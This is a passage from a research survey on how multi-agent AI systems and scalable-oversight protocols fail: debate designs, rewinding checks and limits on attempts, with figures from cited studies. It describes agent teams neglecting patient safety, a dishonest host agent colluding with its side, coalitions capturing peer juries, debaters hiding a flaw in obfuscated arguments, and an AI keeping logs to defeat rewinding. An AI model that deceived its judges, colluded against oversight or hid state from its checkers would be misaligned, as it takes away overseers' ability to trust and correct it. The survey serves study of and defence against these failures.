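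Changing how agents handle messages can help more than changing who sends them. Telling agents to challenge the messages they receive, and adding an inspector to correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost in the two most vulnerable systems. This defense requires the inspector itself to be reliable.

A newer experiment in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* supports this. Seven agents answered common-sense questions, and one of them gave wrong answers while always reporting full confidence. The four strongest agents started with about 84% accuracy. When the agents relied on each other's reported confidence, the strong agents' accuracy fell to between 17% and 39% across three networks, and was lowest in the one where every agent heard all the others. When each agent scored the answers itself, their accuracy stayed between 78% and 82% in all three. The test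 used only 30 questions, but an effect this large is unlikely to be luck. On 100 mathematics problems, having agents score the answers themselves also helped in every network.

### Work that belongs to nobody

A group can also fail when every member is sound. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Treating 27 of the patients with sepsis, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The models therefore had to decide how many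 missed cases to accept.

Either one agent wrote the program, or a manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the last two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how capable the model is or how it behaves alone.

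Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for each member of a group leaving a problem to the others. They used a language model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviours.

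This is good evidence but not proof. The model reading the records had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its findings, although it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for much less of the gap.

Group chats and having agents review each other's code often failed to close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, and doing both raised it by 32. The safety lead helped mainly because teams with a lead tested the program and fixed the problems they found. The specification seems to have made each coder more cautious.

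The failure on the sepsis task occurred without an adversary and largely disappeared when a rule made one agent responsible for the whole, so it counts as structural. But Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choices as their standard, and no program is uniquely correct when goals conflict. They also tested only Claude models and did not test a faulty safety lead.

### A faulty member at the centre

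*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) shows what can happen when the agent with authority is dishonest. Agents from three organisations shared a simulated society in which they could commit crimes and report each other, and a central host ruled on the reports. While the host was honest, there were no crimes. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let 71 of the organisation's crimes through, upheld none of the 42 complaints against its agents, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents could have proposed removing members of the cheating organisation, but none did.

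A script could play the host's role by dismissing every complaint against its own side and upholding every complaint its side makes. A more persuasive host would have gained little, because no other agent had a say in its rulings.

Juries spread this power out, but a large enough group can take them over. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. When the agents had no means of policing each other, 44% to 50% of the proofs in their collections were fraudulent. When they could police each other, they withdrew every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender. But a dishonest coalition of around half the agents could take over the juries and use them to expel honest agents.

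Simple arithmetic may explain why a coalition becomes dangerous at half the population. Suppose each jury is drawn at random from a large population and decides by majority. If 30% of the agents belong to the coalition, it controls 16% of juries of five and 8% of juries of eleven. At 50%, it controls half of all juries of any odd size. Verdicts can also change the population through expulsions. Below half, most juries are honest and tend to expel coalition members, while above half they tend to expel its opponents. The coalition's members need to recognise each other and vote together, which a script can do. EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better. A coalition can't capture an outside jury by growing, but the outside jurors must be honest.

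### What should happen at the deadline

If a group hasn't decided by its deadline, the protocol needs a default outcome. In groups like those in the ETH Zurich experiment, a large share of cases could end in the default even with no adversary.

Suppose the choice is whether to approve or refuse a piece of work. Let b be the share of timed-out work that is bad, H the harm from approving a bad piece, and D the cost of refusing a good one. Refusing is the cheaper default when

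b × H > (1 − b) × D

If 5% of timed-out work is bad, refusal is better when approving a bad piece does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one. Approval might be reasonable for a minor change to a website, but it almost certainly isn't for a change to the software that monitors an AI system.

This calculation treats b as fixed, which is a mistake if an adversary can cause delays. If silence counts as approval, anyone submitting bad work gains by stalling, and the timed-out cases will soon contain much more than 5% bad work. If silence counts as refusal, stalling won't get bad work approved, but one silent member may be able to block everything. The better default therefore depends on whether bad approvals or endless obstruction would do more harm.

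"Refuse" is not always the cautious option either. The committee with the silent member votes on a motion to stop a process, so refusing it leaves the process running. If the process instead needed all five members to renew its permission every week, one silent member would be enough to stop it. In the sepsis task, a program that ran out of time could choose treatment by default, which would cost $3,500 more per patient than discharge but would avoid sending anyone home to die.

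A third option is to record that no decision was made. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents before release, recommends that when an AI judge times out or returns an unreadable answer, the system should mark the case as unassessed and send it for review. This is meant to stop a program from silently recording the timeout as a pass. The rule is sensible, but *AgentTrustCI* did not build or test this part of its design. Review also takes up reviewers' time, and the reviewer may miss the deadline, so the protocol still needs a final default.

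### Recent designs and what they assume

Many fault-tolerant systems for language models have a leader that proposes an answer for the other agents to vote on. If the leader is faulty, the round fails and a new leader has to start again. If a third of the agents never respond and each round's leader is chosen at random, the group needs 1.5 rounds on average, and one run in 81 has at least four failed rounds in a row. This delay is tolerable unless an attacker can find out which agent will lead next and disable it.

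Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader. In their design, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer a question in parallel and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all of them. Like an ordinary median, it limits how far a minority of extreme scores can move the result. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

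The design assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, that agents sign their messages, and that messages have a known maximum delay. The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem does not apply because of the last assumption. That assumption is hard for language models to meet because their response times vary widely, and Jo and Park recommend a generous time limit for generating answers. An agent that never answers can then make everyone wait for the full limit on every question.

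Self-Anchored Consensus, the method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* that kept the strong agents' accuracy near 80%, has no leader or separate evaluators. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours', discards up to F neighbours' answers that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of faulty neighbours any agent might have, which someone has to estimate beforehand.

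The network must also be arranged so that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. Discarding F answers then never cuts off part of the network. With seven agents and three rounds of revision, the method takes 49 calls to a language model, compared with seven for asking each agent once.

The proof guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable neighbour. But the agent assigns those scores itself. If it confidently believes a wrong answer, it may discard correct ones, and if all the agents share a blind spot, they will all give the wrong answer high scores. Both designs can therefore withstand a minority of liars and still approve a mistake that most of the honest agents make.

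## Debates in which the honest side needs more computation

Voting can't correct a mistake that most of a group shares, but in a debate one participant who can point to the mistake may be enough. In their 2018 debate proposal, Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that such a judge can settle only questions whose answers have short, easily checked proofs when a single AI presents the answer, but can settle any question in PSPACE when two debaters argue and both always make the best possible move. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes.

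One example is counting primes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice has to split it again. After 200 rounds only one number is left, and the judge has done 200 additions and needs only an easy test of whether that number is prime.

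The debaters need far more computation than the judge. Alice needs the exact count to be honest, and Bob may need exact counts to know which half is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a computer that does a billion billion steps per second. The theorem still holds because it doesn't limit the debaters' computation. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to match them. Real debaters have limited computation, so the honest side could lose just because refuting a lie takes more computation than telling it.

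### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people can exploit this. In their experiments, human debaters argued about physics problems before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

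They also give a version in formal logic, which shows how it works. Suppose Alice wants to defend a claim, F, that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can check. She then makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can then use another unknown statement to split each claim into two, and Barnes and Christiano give a formula that makes only one of the resulting four claims false. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 claims, and one of them is false.

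Bob can only pick a claim at random, which gives him one chance in 1,024 of exposing the lie. If the judge checks 50 claims, the chance of finding the flaw is about 5%. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 973. Matching the debaters' abilities doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either.

Bob could tell the judge that one of the claims must be false even though he can't say which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument with 1,024 claims. Every claim in the sound argument is true, and so is almost every claim in the flawed one. A judge who sides with Alice when the checks find nothing wrong will accept most flawed arguments, while a judge who sides with Bob will reject long, sound arguments.

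Bob can be certain that a flaw exists without being able to find it. RSA-2048, for example, is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. If Alice insists that it is prime, she can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that no range contains one. To identify the false claim, Bob would have to find a factor, which is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor proves little. They saw no similar way for Bob to answer the physics arguments.

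Honest arguments about physics were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano mapped two of them, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The researchers could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their work therefore shows that the problem exists but doesn't show how often it would decide a debate.

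They concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be wrong only if the argument had many flaws. Each fix that other researchers have since proposed relies on one of these conditions.

### How much skill an obfuscated argument takes

A debater who typed random claims would fail with this strategy. Most of the claims would be false or irrelevant, and Bob could point to almost any of them. In formal logic, though, a short script could produce the argument, because the script only has to fill in a template with statements that nobody in the debate can check.

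In a debate held in ordinary language, a judge would notice statements unrelated to the question. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend choosing a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The subclaim must also give the answer real support and sound like something an honest debater would say. Choosing one takes knowledge of the subject and a sense of what the opponent doesn't know. But Alice doesn't have to know more than Bob, and she never has to defend the particular step that is false.

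Obfuscation therefore falls between a scripted attack and a skilled one. It disappears if the adversary has no skill, so it is not strictly a structural failure. But a better-informed opponent may not prevent it, whereas changing the rules sometimes can. Once somebody has written an obfuscated argument, a script could also repeat it whenever the same question came up.

### Writing out every step

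*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed a protocol that limits how much computation the honest debater needs. One debater, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other, Bob, points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Bob can find a flaw because he can check every step himself and predict how a person would judge it. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, even if the liar has unlimited computation. The judge has to check only one step, however long the argument is.

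This simple version works if everyone would judge each step the same way. For questions on which people differ, Alice gives a probability instead. In one example, she reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study, predicting that 75% of people would find it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks people whether the study is clearly flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

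The number of people needed grows with the square of K, not directly with the length of the argument. K measures how far small shifts in individual judgements can move the final result. Even if K is only 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Constants in a theorem stay the same as the problem grows, but they can still be far too large to be useful. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements. Under the protocol, the honest side wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate raises that share.

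A more basic limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post about the protocol, points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that let it reach an answer in a few steps. A version of the argument that a person could check might be as long as all of the model's training text.

Suppose the short version has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes 1,000 more, so the full argument has about a million steps. If Alice wrote the short version, Bob picked a suspicious step, and Alice expanded only that one, she would write only 2,000 steps. But if Bob can't tell which short step is false, he has to guess, which is the obfuscated arguments problem again.

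### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The same researchers later proposed a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the true answer is yes.
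2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and supports her answer with several subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, taking into account how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it.

In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates imply that his previous one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise every round, so an honest Alice who loses points early can more than recover them when Bob contradicts himself or the person contradicts him. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is.

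Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the argument is certainly wrong and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because he is sure that exactly one subclaim is false. If Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and sends it to the judge, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Saying that 90% is too high doesn't help her either. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim, and would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

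Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each case:

- If Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and makes a stable argument, she earns at least a certain reward on average, however much computation Bob has. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can't change its conclusion much.
- If Alice is dishonest, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward roughly in proportion to how often she is right. It works even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated, and its cost is a limited multiple of the cost of hers.

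That multiple can be large because Bob has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations. The proven limit on his computation more than quadruples with each subclaim that Alice adds to a round, so the theorem is useful only when she uses few subclaims per round.

The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to build Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that would find his strategy, but note that it "cannot be run", because each step requires the true answers that the debate is supposed to discover. They proved that a good estimator of moderate size exists, but ordinary training might not find it. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can reward honesty overall and still give the wrong result on a particular question.

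### Stable arguments and independent evidence

Requiring stability protects the judge but causes some correct arguments to lose. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps is unstable, because one false step can ruin it. If a person had to judge the steps, Bob could defeat a valid proof by expressing slight doubt about each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because although it fails to reward a true answer, it doesn't reward a false one.

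Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proposed a way to make more arguments stable. Alice supports each basic judgement with several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides, so one mistaken piece makes little difference. But if the pieces are not independent, the majority can be wrong more often than the proof allows, and the protocol could reward a false answer. The researchers say that nobody can verify independence by querying the judge, and that verifying it requires some other knowledge of where the evidence comes from. A July 2026 revision of their work corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from their definition of stability, and no longer includes this construction.

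The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, about the 2025 version, examines what happens when errors in the evidence aren't independent. Suppose each of nine pieces of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million cases. If all nine rely on the same source, the majority is wrong once in 100 cases. As with judges who share a blind spot, adding more evidence from that source doesn't help.

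The majority can be wrong more often than it would be with nine copies of one source, which the post describes as the worst case. Suppose that errors always affect exactly five of the nine pieces at once, and a different five each time. Each piece can then be wrong 1% of the time while the majority is wrong 1.8% of the time, and with more pieces the figure approaches 2%. This happens even though the pieces are less correlated than nine copies would be.

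Weaker correlations also matter. If the errors in pieces of evidence have an average correlation of 0.01, the formula for the effective number of votes implies that no number of pieces is worth more than 100 independent ones. That may be enough for one judgement, but the stability proof combines many judgements, so it needs each one to have a much lower error rate.

### Checking subclaims at random

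The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) makes the estimator's job much simpler. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but this time she also states whether each one is true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses immediately, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. A person judges the last subclaim.

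For example, Alice might argue that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 66 papers do, her conclusion is wrong only if at least 17 of those claims are false. In that case, Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it may be only 2%.

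Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim at random using the best probabilities, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, his chance of exposing the lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. The table shows the result when every claim in a three-round debate has the same structure.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Bob's chance in one round | Bob's chance over three rounds |
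|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 59 |
| 50 of 99 subclaims are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 1% | 1 in 970,299 |

Bob has a 1 in 59 chance of exposing the lie in a single debate, but a 95% chance of exposing it at least once in 174 debates. Checking the whole argument, by comparison, could require judging 970,299 subclaims. For the argument in the last row, random checking is no better than an exhaustive search. The rules therefore set a maximum for ρ, and Alice loses if she exceeds it, even if she is right.

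The protocol handles the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, and it works on every individual question instead of on average. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Bob also needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn a person's judgement is to ask for it. In that case, Bob and the judge together need a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ, including those Bob predicts himself. They call their protocol "instance optimal" because this limit applies to each particular argument, not only to the hardest ones. Doing better would require a theory of how human judgement works internally, or some way for Bob to exploit the limits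 on Alice's computation.

### Returning one AI to a saved state

All these debates rely on a second AI that argues for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that uses only one AI and doesn't assume it is honest. The judge saves a copy of the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the saved copy before asking another.

Restoring the copy stops the AI from adjusting its later answers to fit its earlier ones, because it doesn't remember the earlier questions. This has the same effect as having the AI write down its whole argument beforehand, except that the judge reads only small parts of it.

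The method works for conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements behind them changed. If changing any 5% of the judgements would leave the conclusion the same, then a false conclusion must rest on more than 5% false judgements. A judge who checks 90 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one false judgement. The full protocol also verifies that the conclusion follows from the judgements. The method can't help with the argument that had one false claim in 1,024, because changing that single claim would overturn the conclusion.

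Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that called a small image classifier up to 67 million times. The checking program needed a median of about 76 calls. Checking became faster than repeating the computation once the computation reached about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. These figures leave out a one-time preparation step, which the checker can reuse each time the same computation is run.

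The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't restore. An agent with access to a file or an outside server could keep a log of earlier questions and use it to make its answers consistent. Keeping the log takes no skill, so the protocol is only as reliable as the AI's isolation. Isolation is easier to maintain for a model that only answers questions than for an agent that needs the internet to do its work.

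### Theorems and tests with real models

The theorems about debate show what good strategies can achieve under the rules if people judge the simplest steps well enough, but not that training will produce those strategies. Doubly-efficient debate also requires the debaters to predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people give wrong answers on some kinds of question.

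There is little evidence so far about how the newer debate protocols work in practice. Guan and Hou describe *When Debate Fails* (2026) as the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They present it as a study of "incentive misalignment", which suggests that the rewards did not always encourage the behaviour they should in theory.

Ordinary debate has a better record. Kenton and colleagues found that training with a critic reduced a model's tendency to fool its judge. But the critic could read each mathematical solution in full, so the study didn't test arguments too long for the honest side to search. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain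 level of capability. A judge below that level may not be able to settle even the small questions at the end of a debate, and every theorem here depends on the judge being able to do so.

A direct test would train debaters on questions that have known answers but also allow long, obfuscated arguments. Researchers could then compare ordinary recursive debate with the prover-estimator and random-checking versions, using the same models and judge for each. Counting the correct arguments each protocol rejects would matter as much as counting the lies it catches, because a protocol could stop obfuscation completely by rejecting every long argument, including the correct ones.

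## Limits on attempts, submissions and reviewers' time

Repetition can help an adversary, just as checking many judgements at random helps a judge to find a false one. If each attempt to get bad work past a reviewer has a small chance of success, an adversary that keeps trying will probably succeed eventually, even if its attempts never improve.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of bad work, and an adversary can submit as often as it likes. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

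1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an adversary succeeds at least once 64% of the time with fifty attempts and 98% of the time with two hundred. This takes persistence but no skill. Limiting the adversary to one attempt would keep the chance at 2%, so the failure comes from the protocol allowing repeated attempts.

The result can be very different if the attempts depend on each other. If the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same work, resubmitting it gains nothing. Or the reviewer might approve 20% of bad work on one task in ten and none on the rest. The average is still 2%, but an adversary with only one task will usually have one where trying again is useless. Or exactly one of fifty versions of the work might get through, in which case a script that tries each version once will succeed within fifty attempts.

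| Attempts | Independent attempts | Reviewer weak on one task in ten | One version in fifty works, tried in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 20% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 100% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% | 100% |

A more accurate reviewer helps, but the improvement has to be large. Limiting the adversary to a 5% chance of success over 200 independent attempts requires a reviewer that approves only about one in every 3,900 bad pieces of work.

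Limiting the number of attempts is simpler, but honest people sometimes need more than one. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of good work, independently each time. With one attempt, 10% of good work fails and 2% of bad work gets through. The figures are 1% and 4% with two attempts, and 0.1% and 6% with three. After two or three attempts, another one barely helps honest people but still raises the adversary's chances.

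### Weaknesses that a blocking rate hides

The same arithmetic applies when an adversary has many targets rather than many attempts at one target. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, examined catalogues of the tools that AI agents use, such as programs that read files or search databases. Each tool that reads confidential data has a policy stating where the data may go, and a single wrong policy makes the catalogue vulnerable. Karunanithi generated catalogues in which 30% of the tools read confidential data and each of those tools' policies had an independent 8% chance of being wrong.

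| Tools in the catalogue | Policies for confidential data | Attacks blocked | Catalogues with a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 92% | 22% |
| 50 | 15 | 92% | 71% |
| 200 | 60 | 92% | 99% |

A developer who reported only the share of attacks blocked would see no change as the catalogue grew, because that figure describes an average attack. The last column describes what a thorough search would find, which matters more if an adversary can keep looking. The chance of a real leak also depends on whether anyone tries the route and whether something else stops them.

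Karunanithi also had fifteen language models write policies, and found that models that were too permissive with one tool tended to be too permissive with others. If errors clustered that strongly in the generated catalogues, only 35% of catalogues with 200 tools would have a weakness, about as many as if they had five independent policies instead of sixty. But the catalogues with weaknesses would have an average of 13.7 each instead of 4.8. If a single decision set all sixty policies, 8% of catalogues would have a weakness. About 92% of attacks are blocked in all of these cases.

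A panel of judges benefits when its members err independently, because the majority can outvote a mistake. No majority vote corrects a wrong policy, so each independent decision is another chance for a weakness to appear.

With 114 real tools, the policies that the models wrote from the tools' descriptions blocked 89% of attacks on average, but nine of the fifteen models left at least one weakness. When Karunanithi also gave the models written rules to follow, six left at least one. One of the six, an advanced model, blocked 92 of 93 attacks, but its single mistake left its catalogue open.

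### The best of many tries

Repetition can also distort a score, because when several equally good entries each get a slightly random score, the highest will usually be too high. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of two scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the entries' true level, the highest of three 0.85, the highest of ten 1.5, and the highest of 27 about 2.0.

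*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of several scores can only raise a model's ranking, whereas careless votes can raise or lower it.

Singh and colleagues tested how much luck affected the scores by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average. The best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true score. On the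 site's scale, a model with a 22-point lead should win about 53% of votes against the other model. That is a small difference in quality, but it could move a model up several places.

Real versions of a model differ, so some of the advantage is genuine. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models scored between them. Users benefit when a developer releases the better version, and only the part of its score that came from luck is misleading.

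It is hard to know how large that part was in practice. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, and they describe their own simulation inconsistently. In one place they give the gain as about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another as about 50 points from testing twenty. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits models to the ranking.

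They recommended that the site publish every score and let each developer test no more than about three versions at once. Choosing the best of three identical copies would add about 9 points instead of 22. But a developer could still test 27 versions over nine rounds of three, so the limit would also have to cover the total over a longer period.

Collecting new votes is a more direct remedy, because new votes don't favour the version that was lucky before. The site's preliminary scores for privately tested models are based on this idea. If the final score weights old and new votes equally, half of the lucky gain remains on average. Discarding the old votes would remove it completely.

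### A queue that anyone can fill

Many protocols let anyone submit work but have a fixed number of people to check it. Suppose reviewers can check 40 submissions a day and receive 50, so they check 80% of them. If submissions rise to 500 a day, they check only 8%. The extra 450 could be random text, as long as a reviewer has to open each one to find that out.

The damage depends on what happens to unchecked work. Suppose that five of the original fifty submissions are bad, and that checking a bad submission always catches it.

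- If unchecked work goes through, one of the five gets through on an average day before the flood, and 4.6 of them do afterwards.
- If the reviewers turn unchecked work away, they accept 36 of the 45 good submissions before the flood, and 3.6 afterwards.
- If unchecked work waits, the queue grows by 460 submissions a day. After 30 days, it would take the reviewers 345 days to clear it, even if nothing else arrived.

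Reviewers could instead check everything more quickly. An eight-hour day has room for forty checks at twelve minutes each, but 500 checks would leave less than a minute for each. Hurried reviewers will miss more, so each attempt becomes more likely to succeed.

A quick filter can reject random text, so an adversary who wants to flood reviewers has to send plausible submissions. Producing hundreds of them used to take a lot of skilled work, which protected many review systems without the need for a rule. Language models have greatly reduced that work.

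### The caps at arXiv and STOC

arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers before peer review, depended on this kind of protection. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there was once a practical limit to how fast authors could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restricted only people who were well above it. Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The papers from that last month led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

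Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who said a fairly small proportion of authors sent many low-quality papers and took up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month and having three in progress at once. Boboris describes the policy as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that rejected papers count towards the limit, so the rule restricts attempts as well as successes. Papers that a co-author submits do not count, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by having different co-authors submit their papers.

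In October, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the author cap slowed this growth.

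The limit of two papers a month was meant to share the moderators' time more fairly, and it does not restrict the many researchers who submit fewer. The total may therefore also be the wrong measure of whether it worked. Better measures would be how much of the moderators' time still goes to the heaviest submitters and how long everyone else waits.

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limited each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. The organisers thought it reasonable to expect between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC later posted a public list of 1,665 submissions. That is an average of about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, compared with about 8 if there had been 800 submissions.

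The limit might have prevented a larger increase, but it did not keep submissions within the expected range. It applies to each author separately, so total submissions can still rise with the number of authors. Counting the authors with exactly five papers on the public list would give a rough idea of how often the limit mattered. Growth at other conferences varied too much to show whether the limit reduced submissions. According to the same STOC document, submissions rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

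The two caps also interact. STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's deadline of 2 November. A sole author of five papers who began posting them in October could post two that month and two more on the first two days of November, but the fifth would miss the deadline. An author with willing collaborators could have asked one of them to post it. STOC also allowed people to request exceptions.

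### Identity checks

A cap on submissions works only if the protocol can detect when two accounts belong to the same person. If the limit is two per account, an adversary needs 250 accounts to send 500 submissions. At a minute per account, setting them up takes just over four hours, and a script could do it faster. Creating many false identities to get around a rule is called a Sybil attack, and it defeats any per-account limit, however strict.

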